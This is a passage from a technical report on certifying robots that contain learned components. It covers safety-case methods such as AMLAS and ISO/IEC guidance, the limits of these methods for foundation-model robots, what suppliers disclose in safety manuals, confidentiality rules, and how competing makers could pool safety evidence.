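      - *Evidence:* 3,000 independent approaches without a miss, a safety case for the network.
      - *Assumption:* such approaches happen at most once in 500 hours.
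  - **Claim 1.5:** No fault in the learned software can prevent a stop that the scanners demand.
    - *Evidence:* separate hardware, a review of every connection, tests with deliberate faults.

The safety case also has to cover the remaining risk. Someone who runs at 3 metres a second needs 1.65 metres of clearance, so the base may hit them. The network will miss some people. Workers may also disable a device that stops the robot too often, and DGUV warns that unwanted stops give them an incentive to do so. The maker can reduce these risks with warning lights, marked floors and training, but it has to state what risk remains and why that is acceptable.

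### What assessors accept for learned components

A robot is easiest to assess when a conventional safety controller limits what its learned software can do. The network in the warehouse robot can trigger additional stops but cannot cancel any. If the network's signal fails or arrives late, the controller stops the arm. An assessor can therefore examine the scanner-controlled stops almost as if the network did not exist.

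Some designs let a neural network switch off a robot's protection. Autonomous forklifts often stop needlessly inside trailers because their sensors mistake the walls for obstacles. NVIDIA describes a system that uses cameras on the building to look for workers and temporarily switches off the forklift's onboard protection when they detect nobody in the loading area. A monitor checks for blocked cameras and unfamiliar conditions, and a separate controller restores the protection if it detects a problem. TÜV Rheinland inspected this safety concept. But if the network misses a worker in good light, the monitor may not detect the error, and the forklift drives with its protection off. An assessor should therefore treat such a network as part of the safety function, even if a conventional controller gives the final command.

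When a network does carry a safety function, the maker can build a separate safety case for it with AMLAS, a method from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages. For the warehouse robot, they would look roughly like this:

1. **Scope:** Take the network's task from the robot's safety case, here to stop the arm when somebody leans over a pallet.
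2. **Requirements:** Turn the task into something measurable, such as fewer than 1 miss in 1,000 approaches and a response within 0.1 seconds, in every posture and light level found in the warehouse.
3. **Data:** Collect images that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and keep separate sets for development, internal tests and final verification.
4. **Learning:** Train the network and record the reasons for the main design choices.
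5. **Verification:** Have people who did not develop the network test it on images it has never seen.
6. **Deployment:** Test it inside the robot, check in operation that the assumptions still hold, and plan for wrong outputs.

Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking in cars and lists 34 pieces of evidence in total. Some of them reveal problems that a test score would hide. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical network whose measured errors fell by 30% when the same three specialists decided the correct answers by discussion instead of majority vote. The warehouse robot's score could similarly change depending on whether the people labelling the images count an arm behind a shelf as a person.

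The acceptable level of risk has to come from the robot's own risk assessment because AMLAS does not set one, so a complete AMLAS file can still describe a network that is not good enough. The method allows a less strict target for the network if a conventional device shares the task. If a simple distance sensor at chest height caught nine in ten of the people leaning over pallets, the network could miss 1 in 100 of the rest, which takes only about 300 approaches to show. This works only if the two devices do not tend to miss the same people.

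International guidance is less detailed. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers AI used inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. The warehouse robot involves the first two.

TR 5469 offers only guidance, but its planned successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, states that Part 1 of TS 22440 is meant to be used with existing functional safety standards. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. NVIDIA, which has a commercial interest in the requirements, says it leads the group writing TS 22440.

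UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that dates from 2020, requires a safety case and lists topics the case has to address, but mostly leaves the maker to choose the methods and justify the targets. It also calls for independent assessment. The standard was written mainly for self-driving vehicles. A robot maker can use it to find gaps in an argument, but it doesn't specify how fast an arm may move near a person's head.

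### Where foundation models outrun these methods

All these methods assume that someone can state in advance what the learned component has to do. This is fairly easy for a person detector and much harder for a robot that learns whole sequences of actions. AMLAS mainly covers networks that learn from labelled examples before use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to software that learns by trial and error, whose safety cannot be judged well from single actions. The paper demonstrates the method on a simulated wheeled vehicle that had to reach its goal on at least 60% of missions, a much less demanding case than a factory robot at level d.

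The problem is greatest with foundation models, large networks that learn from broad data and can turn a spoken instruction directly into movements. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, argue that nobody can list all the hazards of a robot that does open-ended tasks. A robot told to clean a kitchen must not mix bleach with ammonia, and one that tidies a bedroom must not leave a blanket on a heater. Limits on position, speed and force do little to prevent such mistakes, or to stop a robot from handing a knife to a toddler.

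This undermines both the hazard list, which is the first step of the safety case, and the statistics. Three thousand approaches are a meaningful sample because the maker can describe what an approach is and how approaches vary. No comparable description exists for everything a customer might ask a general-purpose robot to do. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that exhaustive specification and testing before deployment are infeasible in such settings.

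Researchers have proposed ways to recover part of the old approach. Foundation models are too large and opaque for existing tools that prove properties of software. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) therefore add a small, separate safety component that uses a few simple sensor readings, and verify only that component. They tested the idea in three simulated settings and transferred one task to a real robot. The method suits requirements such as avoiding collisions and staying inside a workspace, which a conventional safety controller can also handle to some extent, but it does not address the bleach example.

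Kim and colleagues propose two gates outside the foundation model, one to reject unsafe plans and one to block unsafe movements. An assessor could examine the movement gate much like an ordinary safety controller. But the plan gate has to interpret the situation, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that existing plan-checkers based on language models can hallucinate and be manipulated. The assessor would then need a safety case for the plan-checker too, and its hazard list would have the same gaps.

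For now, a maker can still get a meaningful assessment of a robot that runs on a foundation model by limiting what the robot does. If the warehouse robot used such a model to decide how to grip items, the scanners and the safety controller would protect people from the base and the arm as before. The maker would also have to restrict the items it handles, for example by excluding blades, chemicals and damaged batteries, and show that the robot cannot accept other tasks. Certification of that robot would provide very little evidence about the safety of the same model in a kitchen.

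### The examination

The assessor begins with the documents, checking that the hazard list, claims and evidence fit together, that the reports describe the robot the maker will sell, and that each standard applies. For industrial arms, Hartmann and colleagues note that the table linking each requirement in Part 1 of ISO 10218 to ways of checking it has grown from 8 pages to nearly 19. The maker can withhold much of the file from everyone except the assessor.

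This stage exposes many defects. A typical one is a valid component certificate used outside its scope. Suppose the scanner is certified to level d, but its safety manual forbids mounting it behind a cover. If the maker has put it behind tinted plastic to protect it from pallets, the certificate does not apply to that installation. A maker can also rely on ISO 10218-2 for the moving base, which the standard excludes, or advertise a "certified collaborative robot" although the standard allows only a complete application to be validated as collaborative.

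*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a humanoid work cell built from components capable of performance level e, the highest, but claims no certified level for the complete system. The humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride, so the published separation distance is only a bound based on the worst measured stop.

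Next, the assessor looks for ways each claim could be false. For the pallets, it would ask where the figure of once in 500 hours comes from. If the maker counted in one warehouse with wide aisles, a customer with pallets along every aisle might see ten times as many such approaches, and so ten times as many misses. The maker would have to turn the figure into a condition in the manual that a customer can check, such as a minimum distance between pallets and picking positions.

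The assessor then watches tests and chooses some of the conditions itself. Suppose the base stops 30 times with its heaviest load. The average stopping time is 0.28 seconds, but the longest is 0.34 seconds. The safety case has to use the longest time or a higher figure, since 30 stops are unlikely to include the worst possible one. With a stopping time of 0.34 seconds and a stopping distance of 0.17 metres, the required separation rises from 1.09 to 1.17 metres. A scanner range of 1.10 metres, which met the earlier requirement, would be too short.

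In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause faults, such as disconnecting a scanner, holding a brake relay closed, cutting the power or covering a camera lens. Freezing the camera picture is an especially useful test. If the last image shows nobody, the network keeps analysing it and reporting on time that the area is clear. A controller that only checks whether reports arrive will not detect the fault. The maker can fix this by attaching the time of capture to each image and having the controller reject old ones. NVIDIA's system discards outdated detections in a similar way.

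The assessor records its findings and grades them by severity. The maker can correct the design, supply more evidence or narrow the intended use. In the example, the maker would remove the plastic cover, lengthen the scanner's range and repeat the affected tests. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, someone who did not take part in the evaluation then decides whether to certify the robot. That person reads the file afresh but works for the same company as the evaluators.

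The hardest decision is whether to certify the camera-controlled stop, which relies on the network. A cautious assessor would certify the scanner-controlled stops at level d but refuse level c for the camera-controlled one, because ISO 13849 gives no accepted way to derive a level from a miss rate. The maker could then add a certified conventional sensor at chest height or forbid picking next to pallets. Another assessor might accept the AMLAS file and the 3,000 approaches as evidence of equivalent protection. Competent assessors can reasonably disagree until TS 22440 or a similar standard settles the matter. Either way, the maker would need new evidence if it retrained the network.

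### Confirmation bias

Critics object that engineers writing a safety case have to argue for a conclusion their employer has already chosen. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this criticism in 2011 and recommended that analysts look for ways a system could be unsafe.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft type. One of these aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had generally assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, and had left 40% of the identified hazards open. An independent adviser had supported their work. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making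 them shorter and more focused on risk, and proposed calling them "risk cases".

Confirmation bias can also affect numerical evidence. A network that misses 1 in 1,000 people has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires it to detect the person in all 3,000 approaches. If the maker retrains the network after each failure and tests ten versions on new approaches, none of them any better, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The engineers may sincerely believe that the last version solved the problem. The assessor therefore needs a record of every attempt, and the maker should fix the pass mark and the number of attempts before testing starts.

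Defenders of safety cases reply that the bias comes from people and their incentives, and that a checklist does not remove it. An engineer who wants a robot to pass can tick boxes as generously as they can write arguments, but a written argument can at least be challenged. This reply is convincing only if somebody is there with enough time to challenge the argument. The maker can pay a separate team to write the case against the robot and list observations that would disprove each claim. AMLAS helps a little because it requires evidence that the verification was independent of the network's development.

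The assessor can miss hazards too, because a fluent argument draws attention to the ones the maker thought of. To guard against this, the assessor can write its own hazard list before reading the maker's and then compare the two. If the assessor's list includes a worker leaning over a pallet and the maker's does not, the maker's method of finding hazards has failed, and the maker needs to fix that method as well as add the missing hazard.

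## Separating what can be disclosed from what stays secret

A robot maker can usually keep its source code, training data and neural network parameters secret from customers and competitors without making anyone less safe. But withholding the conditions under which its safety evidence holds is unsafe, because anyone who installs the robot or builds one of its components into another machine has to meet them. Several industries already divide their safety documents roughly this way, and most of their methods would suit robots.

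### Who needs to see what

Suppose the maker of the warehouse robot also sells its person detector (the cameras, the neural network and the computer that runs it) to other companies that build robots. It could divide its safety evidence among readers like this:

| Material | Assessor | Regulator | Component buyer | Competitor | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | All | All, on request | All about the detector | Those in the safety manual | Main claims and certificate scope |
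| Argument structure | All | All, on request | Outline for the detector | None | None |
| Assumptions of use | All | All, on request | All about the detector | Those in the safety manual | Those that affect bystanders |
| Test protocols | All | All, on request | Enough to repeat the main tests | Published methods | Short summary |
| Results | All, including failed attempts | All, on request | Failure and miss rates, by condition | Those in the safety manual | Remaining risks |
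| Training data | Samples, viewed at the maker's site | Description, more if necessary | Description of people, places and lighting | None | None |
| Source code and network parameters | Safety software, viewed at the maker's site | Only if necessary to check compliance | None | None | None |

The regulator's column broadly follows European law. The other columns are judgements about what each reader needs. A component buyer, for example, needs to know what the training images show, but doesn't need the images. If its staff wear hooded jackets in a cold store, a statement that 3% of the images include hoods is more useful than the images.

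Manufacturers may guard the structure of a safety case's argument more closely than they need to. Wheeled robots with scanners and an arm have much the same hazards, so a competitor would learn little from a claim tree with the numbers removed. An unusual claim could still reveal a new design, such as a gripper that senses skin through its motor currents.

The public gets the least information, although bystanders bear some of the risk and never signed a contract. European law requires the instructions for a complete machine to describe the remaining risks and the precautions users must take. But those instructions go to the buyer, and a visitor to a warehouse where the robot works will probably never read them.

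### Safety manuals

IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, requires a safety manual, but not a certificate, for every component that a supplier describes as compliant. *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (61508 Association, 2022) explains that a component with a certificate but no manual therefore does not comply. The supplier knows how its component can fail but not where customers will use it, and the integrator, the company that builds it into a robot, does not know its design.

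For the person detector, the process would run as follows:

1. The supplier writes down the use it assumes, such as an indoor warehouse with at least 100 lux of light, cameras 1.2 to 1.5 metres above the floor and a robot no faster than 1 metre a second.
2. It develops and tests the detector for that use.
3. An assessor examines the design in confidence, and checks that the manual is complete and correct for the stated conditions.
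4. The supplier makes the manual available to anyone considering the detector for a safety function.
5. The integrator compares every condition with its own robot and workplace.

The manual also has to describe each way the component can fail, because only the integrator can tell which failures are dangerous. If the detector registers a person who is not there, the warehouse robot stops. The same false alarm could injure someone if the robot has two legs and falls when it loses power.

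The 61508 Association warns integrators against relying on the certificate alone, because its figures may describe the best case and the same product in another configuration may not reach any safety level. Engineers can predict failure rates only to within a factor of about ten. A stated rate of two dangerous failures per ten million hours satisfies performance level d, but a true rate ten times higher would satisfy only level c. The manual should therefore give a range rather than a single figure with two decimal places.

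A good manual also specifies who is responsible for which tasks. The OPC Foundation's *Safety manual*, part of a specification for safety messages between machines, makes the end user, the equipment maker or both responsible for checking cables and network addresses. The component's manual must explain how to do this.

The Association holds that the information in a safety manual must be freely available to all potential users, which in practice includes competitors. NVIDIA releases its note on safety use only under a confidentiality agreement, which is hard to reconcile with the Association's position if the note contains what a safety manual should. The assessor's report, by contrast, is generally confidential. IEC 61508 requires evidence for the manual's claims, but an integrator who cannot see the report has to trust the assessor's judgement of that evidence.

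### Safety elements out of context

Carmakers buy many parts that suppliers design before knowing which car will use them. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls such a part a safety element out of context. The supplier develops the part based on assumptions about what the vehicle will require of it and what the rest of the vehicle will do. The carmaker then has to establish that these assumptions hold. *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) considers treating software that divides a computer between programs as a safety element out of context. According to the paper, if an assumption does not fit, someone has to analyse the consequences before using the part.

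Configurable products can take much longer to verify. *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024) explains that a supplier should verify a configurable element in every configuration or justify leaving some out. A person detector with ten on/off settings has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. If each needs 100 hours of staged approaches, the supplier would need more than 100,000 hours of tests, so it would do better to sell three or four fixed versions.

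ISO 26262 mainly concerns faults, while ISO 21448, another automotive standard, deals with weaknesses that appear without any fault, such as a neural network's missed detections. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes how a supplier records the conditions that trigger these weaknesses and its assumptions about how the component will be used, so that the carmaker can check them against the whole vehicle. For the person detector, the supplier might record that it misses one hooded person in 50 in dim light.

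A supplier has a commercial reason to leave that sentence out, because competitors would quote it to customers, but the integrator needs it more than almost anything else in the file. An assessor who sees both companies' safety cases can look for gaps in either. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends checking whether the manufacturer considered every relevant aspect of real use, and whether the supplier considered how its component would fit into the manufacturer's system.

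### Modular safety cases

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing a claim tree as a diagram, with each claim shown as a "goal". *ACCESS* (2024) describes how engineers can also use GSN to divide a large safety case into modules and reuse a component's safety case in another system. An "away goal" lets one module refer to a claim that another module supports, and a contract module connects the two.

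The warehouse robot's safety case could support its claim about people leaning over pallets with an away goal that cites the detector's miss rate. The contract module would record that the detector needs 100 lux and the warehouse provides 200. The detailed argument and evidence would stay in the supplier's module, which only the assessor would open.

The supplier shows that the guarantee G holds if the assumptions A hold, and the integrator shows that A holds in its robot. Together these establish G, and neither party needs the other's proof. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) develops this approach so that engineers can assure each component without knowledge of the others. The approach also confines some changes to the module that connects the components.

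Engineers still have to check that the contracts are complete, which is difficult when the contracts omit important facts. Suppose an integrator buys person detectors from two suppliers, each guaranteed to miss no more than 1 person in 100. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same person at most once in 10,000 times. But if the suppliers trained their networks on the same public images, which show hardly any people wearing hoods, both may miss the same people, and the combined rate could be as high as 1 in 100 even though both guarantees are true. An assessor with access to both modules could discover this shared weakness, which the integrator could not find from the contracts alone.

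### The declaration of incorporation

In the European Union, a robot arm sold without a gripper comes with a declaration of incorporation. The declaration lists the essential safety requirements the maker has applied and fulfilled, and states that the arm must not be put into service until the final machine has its own declaration of conformity. In it, the maker also commits to sending relevant information to national authorities on a reasoned request, while keeping its intellectual property rights.

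The integrator receives this declaration and the assembly instructions, which must describe the conditions for incorporating the arm safely. The maker keeps its drawings, risk assessment and test reports in a technical file for the authorities. This protects the maker's secrets well, but the integrator may learn too little. The Machinery Regulation mentions the remaining risks in its rules on instructions for a complete machine but not in its list for assembly instructions, although the general duty to describe safe conditions may cover some of them. An integrator should ask for the remaining risks and the failure rates of the arm's safety functions in the purchase contract.

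### Showing secrets to the regulator alone

American medical device regulation has a more formal solution. A device maker may need a supplier's material or process, but the supplier may not want its customer to know how it works. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), the supplier can describe it in a master file submitted to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Device Master Files* sets out the procedure:

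1. The supplier submits the file, and the FDA gives it a number.
2. The supplier gives its customer a letter that authorises the FDA to consult the file for a named device.
3. The customer puts the letter in its own application.
4. The FDA reads the application together with the file, which the customer does not have to see.

Several customers can refer to the same file. The supplier must tell them before it changes its product or process, and it cannot withdraw its authorisation once the FDA has used the file and approved the device. However, an incomplete file can harm a customer's application even though the customer could not check the file.

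Freedom of information law also limits secrecy. The FDA can withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but not material that the supplier has already published. For devices that need full premarket approval, it must publish a detailed summary of the safety and effectiveness data behind its decision.

The clear advantage of a master file over a safety manual is that the same reviewer sees both the supplier's secrets and the customer's intended use, and can notice when they do not match. Robots have no direct equivalent. European authorities do not approve ordinary robots before sale, so there is no office where every detector supplier could deposit a file. A certifier could offer something similar by holding the supplier's file and consulting it, with permission, whenever it assesses a robot that contains the detector. But the supplier's customers would all have to use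 that certifier unless others also had access to the file.

### Legal secrecy and its limits

The law protects a manufacturer that opens its files to a notified body. Article 30(10) of the European Union's Machinery Regulation binds the body's staff to professional secrecy about everything they learn in the assessment, and requires that trade secrets be protected. After a type-examination, the body may release its report only with the manufacturer's agreement, except where its duties to its supervising authority require otherwise. Other notified bodies can obtain copies of certificates but have no general right to the technical file.

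The protection does not extend to the authorities of the member state where the notified body works. The Commission and all member states can also ask for the technical file and the test results. Article 49 requires everyone who applies the Regulation to keep trade secrets confidential "unless disclosure is in the public interest", which it does not define. It also lets authorities issue warnings, so if the detector failed to detect people in hoods, an authority could presumably tell the public, even if the maker regarded its miss rates as secret.

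Article 30(10) covers only the Regulation's own assessment procedures, so a maker that hires an assessor voluntarily has to rely on the contract and on the confidentiality rules in accreditation standards.

Source code has extra protection. Customers and competitors have no right to it, and Annex IV requires the technical file to include the code or programming logic of safety-related software only when a national authority makes a reasoned request and needs it to check compliance.

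It is less clear whether a notified body can demand the source code. The application for type-examination must include the whole technical file. The rules on full quality assurance specifically mention the source code item, while those on unit verification leave it out. But the item refers only to requests from authorities, so a manufacturer could argue that an assessor has no automatic right to the code. An assessor can hardly judge safety software without it, so the manufacturer and assessor should agree on access in their contract.

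The rules also fit neural networks badly, because the Regulation defines source code as the installed software in a form that humans can understand, and millions of parameters hardly meet that definition. An authority could argue that the parameters are "programming logic", or use its broader right to all information necessary to demonstrate conformity. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the file must also describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations and the data and testing behind it. The manufacturer can meet that duty by describing the data, without disclosing the images themselves.

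### What cryptography could add

Legal secrecy depends on people keeping their word. Cryptography can replace some of that trust, but only for claims about files and calculations.

The simplest tool is a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. In practice, nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint. A manufacturer could give the assessor a fingerprint of its network before the assessor chooses the test scenes. If the network tested later has the same fingerprint, the manufacturer could not have adjusted it to suit those scenes.

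Such a commitment hides a large file well, but a short file needs a random number mixed in. Otherwise, anyone could discover a secret score from 3,000 approaches by calculating the fingerprints of all 3,001 possible scores and seeing which one matches.

Hashing is the most practical of these tools. Some robot arms and safety scanners already display a checksum, a simpler kind of fingerprint, so that technicians can see whether anyone has changed the safety settings. The Machinery Regulation also requires a machine to identify the installed software it needs to operate safely, and a hash would do this precisely. A fingerprint does not show that the network works well or that the maker has reported every test. It also does not prove which network a robot is running, unless the robot contains hardware that reliably measures the robot's software.

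A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps its contents hidden even from the computer's owner. The maker could load its encrypted network, the assessor could load its secret test images, and the enclave would release only how many people the network failed to detect. It could also sign a statement identifying the program that produced the result. If the assessor limited the number of attempts, it could then reuse its images for competing products without any maker training on them.

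The result would still apply only to those images. It would not show how the network performs with the robot's own cameras or whether the robot brakes in time. Both sides would also have to trust the processor's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves. For a single assessment, an offline computer in a locked room would give about the same protection.

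A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A maker could prove that a network with a certain fingerprint detects the person in at least 2,997 of 3,000 given images, while keeping the network's parameters secret. Researchers have produced proofs of this general kind for image-recognition networks, but creating one takes far more computing than running the network. For a fixed-rule controller, a maker could in principle prove that no combination of inputs produces a speed command above the limit. Neither proof would show whether a brake is worn or a hazard is missing from the list.

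There is no well-known case of a certifier relying on an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof to approve a robot controller. An assessor bound by secrecy can inspect the code, so it has little need for either. These tools would be more useful for convincing buyers or competitors, who cannot inspect the code.

### Ariane 5: an assumption that nobody checked

*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the destruction of the European rocket Ariane 5 on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, to software taken from Ariane 4. The software was part of the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's position and movement.

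One part of the software aligned the system before launch and had no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that engineers could restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need this feature. The project kept it anyway, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

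The alignment software converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which cannot hold values above 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables at risk of a conversion error but protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They believed the other three would stay well within range. This was correct for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and the number exceeded this limit about 30 seconds after lift-off.

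The backup unit, which ran the same software, shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then mistook diagnostic data for flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up. *Design by Contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997) puts the loss at about $500 million.

Several partners had agreed to the assumption and nobody had kept it as a trade secret, but it was buried in so much documentation that the Inquiry Board considered it "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The system's specification did not state the resulting limits on its use. The Board wanted a "declaration of limitation" stating such limits to be mandatory for every mission-critical device.

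Jézéquel and Meyer argue that the limit should have been written into the code as a condition that software tools can test automatically. They think this would probably have prevented the accident, but another engineer, Ken Garlington, disputed this. A written condition would have helped reviewers. But an automatic check could have revealed the problem in a test only if the test had used Ariane 5's flight path. The partners had jointly agreed to leave that path out of the system's specification, so the supplier never had to test for it. The Board found that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault.

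The supplier and the robot builder therefore both have to disclose information. If a builder puts the warehouse detector on a delivery robot that drives at 3 metres a second, the supplier may know that motion blur makes its network miss people, but it can warn the builder only if it knows the robot's speed. A builder that wants to keep its new robot secret has to look up the detector's speed limit in the manual and test the detector at the robot's full speed itself.

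### What an integrator must always be told

The 61508 Association's checklist for safety manuals has 22 items, mostly about hardware and conventional software. Adapted for learned components, and with the lessons of Ariane 5 added, the minimum for an integrator would be:

- **Version:** the exact hardware, software and settings that the evidence covers, and how to check what is installed.
- **Function:** what the component does for safety, with its range and its longest response time.
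- **Conditions of use:** the permitted range of everything that affects the result, such as light, camera height and robot speed, and what happens outside that range.
- **Failures:** how the component can fail, how often, and what signal it then sends.
- **Known weaknesses:** situations in which it performs badly without any fault, with miss rates and the number of tests behind them.
- **Shared causes:** chips, software or training data that could make it fail together with another device.
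- **The integrator's duties:** the monitoring, tests and maintenance that the evidence takes for granted, and when to replace the component.
- **Limits of the assessment:** what the assessor left out, and any conditions on the certificate.
- **News:** changes and newly discovered dangers, and whom to tell about a failure.

Suppliers will probably object most to the item on known weaknesses. But a competitor can find many of these weaknesses by buying a detector and testing it, so secrecy mainly hides them from integrators who lack the time or money to run such tests. None of the items requires the supplier to reveal source code, network parameters or individual training images.

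If a supplier refuses to provide one of these facts, the integrator can still use the detector to plan smoother routes but should not rely on it in the safety case.

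## Pooling safety evidence among competing manufacturers

Competing robot makers could share much of the work of proving their machines safe without sharing their designs. Sharing a whole component would save the most money, but a hidden error in that component could then end up in every maker's robots. Other industries have pooled safety evidence for decades, sometimes because the law required it, and robot makers could copy many of their rules.

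### Four things makers can pool

| What makers pool | Who gains most | Who can free-ride | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument templates | Makers that have never written a safety case | Anyone who uses the template without helping to improve it | Very little |
| Test protocols | Makers whose customers and assessors each want different tests | Makers that leave the development work to others | Planned uses, if a maker asks for an unusual test |
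| Incident data | Makers with small fleets, which see few failures of their own | Makers that read the others' reports and hide their own | Failures, customers and fleet sizes |
| Components with their certificates | Makers that sell too few robots to spread the cost | Makers that join after the others have paid | Sales figures and details of the robots that use the component |

Free-riding on templates does little harm, because an extra reader adds no burden. It is most serious with incident data, because a maker that hides its accidents still gets everyone else's warnings and looks safer than the makers that report honestly.

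### Argument templates for drilling rigs

Offshore drilling contractors compete for the same contracts, yet they wrote a common guide to safety cases. The United Kingdom began to require safety cases offshore after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. Other countries followed with different rules, which was awkward for companies that move their rigs between countries. Spackman (2010), in *IADC’s experience in the implementation of Performance-Based Regulation*, told the US Congress that the contractors' trade association, IADC, responded by developing the common guide.

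IADC's first attempt was a commissioned workbook that relied on numerical estimates for extremely rare disasters. Spackman, an IADC vice president, admitted that it was cumbersome and that its results were hard to explain to the crew. According to Killalea's *Be a safety hero*, a column in IADC's magazine, regulators also objected that the templates made it look as if IADC was assessing the risk, when the company responsible for the rig should have been doing so.

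IADC's 2003 guidelines leave the assessment to each company. They cover the company's management system, the rig and its equipment, risk management, emergency response and performance monitoring. They list common major hazards, from blowouts to helicopter crashes, and an appendix matches their contents to the rules of seven countries. Diamond Offshore, for example, followed them in the safety case for its rig Ocean Onyx.

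Makers of wheeled robots with arms could write a template like IADC's guidelines, with a common hazard list and a table matching each part of the safety argument to the Machinery Regulation, ISO 10218 and UL 3300. The regulators' objection would still apply, because every maker that copied the list might overlook a hazard it left out, such as the danger to a worker leaning over a pallet. An assessor should ask each maker which hazards it added to the list and why. The wide use of IADC's guidelines shows that rivals can agree on a template, but it isn't evidence that rigs became safer.

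### Test protocols for robots

Robotics already has shared test protocols. COVR, an EU-funded project, published step-by-step instructions in an online toolkit for measuring the safety of robots that work near people. *Validating Safety in Human–Robot Collaboration* (2021) explains that COVR organised the protocols by "safety skill", meaning a robot's ability to reduce a specific risk, for example by keeping its distance from people. A robot in a public place and a driverless vehicle in a factory pose similar risks, so nearly the same test can serve both.

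The protocols help makers find and meet the relevant standards but do not replace them. They pool methods but not results, so two makers can measure contact force in the same way and keep their measurements secret. Makers can share the protocols easily because they do not have to disclose their results, but they also do not learn from each other's failures.

In *D2.4 Policy brief for standard and policymakers*, Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021) collected developers' complaints about gaps and contradictions in robot standards in a shared repository. It was initially a large spreadsheet, which they planned to open to policymakers. They concluded that robotics lacks a common platform where everyone involved can share and learn.

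An open safety case would combine a template with a worked example. The closest well-known one is for SMIRK, a pedestrian detector for emergency braking in cars. Its developers published the safety case and the code, but they trained and tested the detector in simulation, so it is more a teaching example than a product. There is no well-known equivalent for the control software of a commercial robot. A manufacturer could copy the argument from such a case but would still need evidence from its own machine.

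### Shared test results for chemicals

European chemical companies have to share actual results. Under REACH, the EU's chemicals law, companies that register the same substance generally submit their safety data jointly, and they must share tests on vertebrate animals. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016) sets rules for dividing the cost:

- The agreement lists every piece of data with its price.
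- A company pays only for data that it needs for its own registration.
- If the companies cannot agree on a formula, they pay equal shares.
- When a newcomer joins and pays, the earlier members get part of their money back.
- Members keep yearly cost records for at least 12 years after the latest study.

The European Chemicals Agency's *Guidance on data sharing* (2022) gives an example in which seven companies share the cost of safety studies. One owns the best study, worth €158,300, two own slightly cheaper studies that also go into the file, and four own none. Under the formula they choose, the four without studies pay €28,511 each, and the two with cheaper studies pay just under €8,000 each. The owner of the best study receives €129,781, so it also bears about €28,500 of the cost.

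Companies can hire a trustee, a person or firm with no links to any of them, to handle confidential figures. If each company's share of the costs depends on its sales, it gives the trustee its sales figure and gets back only its own invoice. The trustee can also publish totals, but should combine at least three real figures so that nobody can work out an individual one. For sensitive documents, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) suggests a reading room where visitors cannot make copies, or a neutral expert who reads the document for everyone.

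Although the system was backed by law, the Commission wrote in its 2016 regulation that data-sharing had fallen short of expectations, and that this had especially harmed small and medium-sized companies. Lexgo's *ECHA publishes REACH and BPR data sharing dispute decisions* lists frequent complaints in 25 REACH disputes, including opaque cost breakdowns and unjustified yearly price rises. ECHA's *Typical cost elements in data sharing* also reminds companies that joint submission is not meant to earn the lead company a profit. Robot makers would do well to agree on a cost-sharing formula before testing starts.

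The REACH approach suits evidence about a shared component better than evidence about complete robots. A registered substance has largely the same hazards whichever company sells it, but a person detector's performance changes with its mounting height and the robot's speed.

### Incident data in aviation and nuclear power

Airlines pool data about flights that ended safely to find dangers before they cause a crash. The FAA and the American aviation industry launched the programme, ASIAS, in 2007. It combines aircraft recordings with voluntary reports by crews. Under the main rules in ASIAS's *About*, airlines submit data voluntarily and keep ownership of it, and nobody uses it to punish them. A research organisation called MITRE holds the data. Airlines cannot directly see each other's submissions, but they can compare themselves with an anonymous average.

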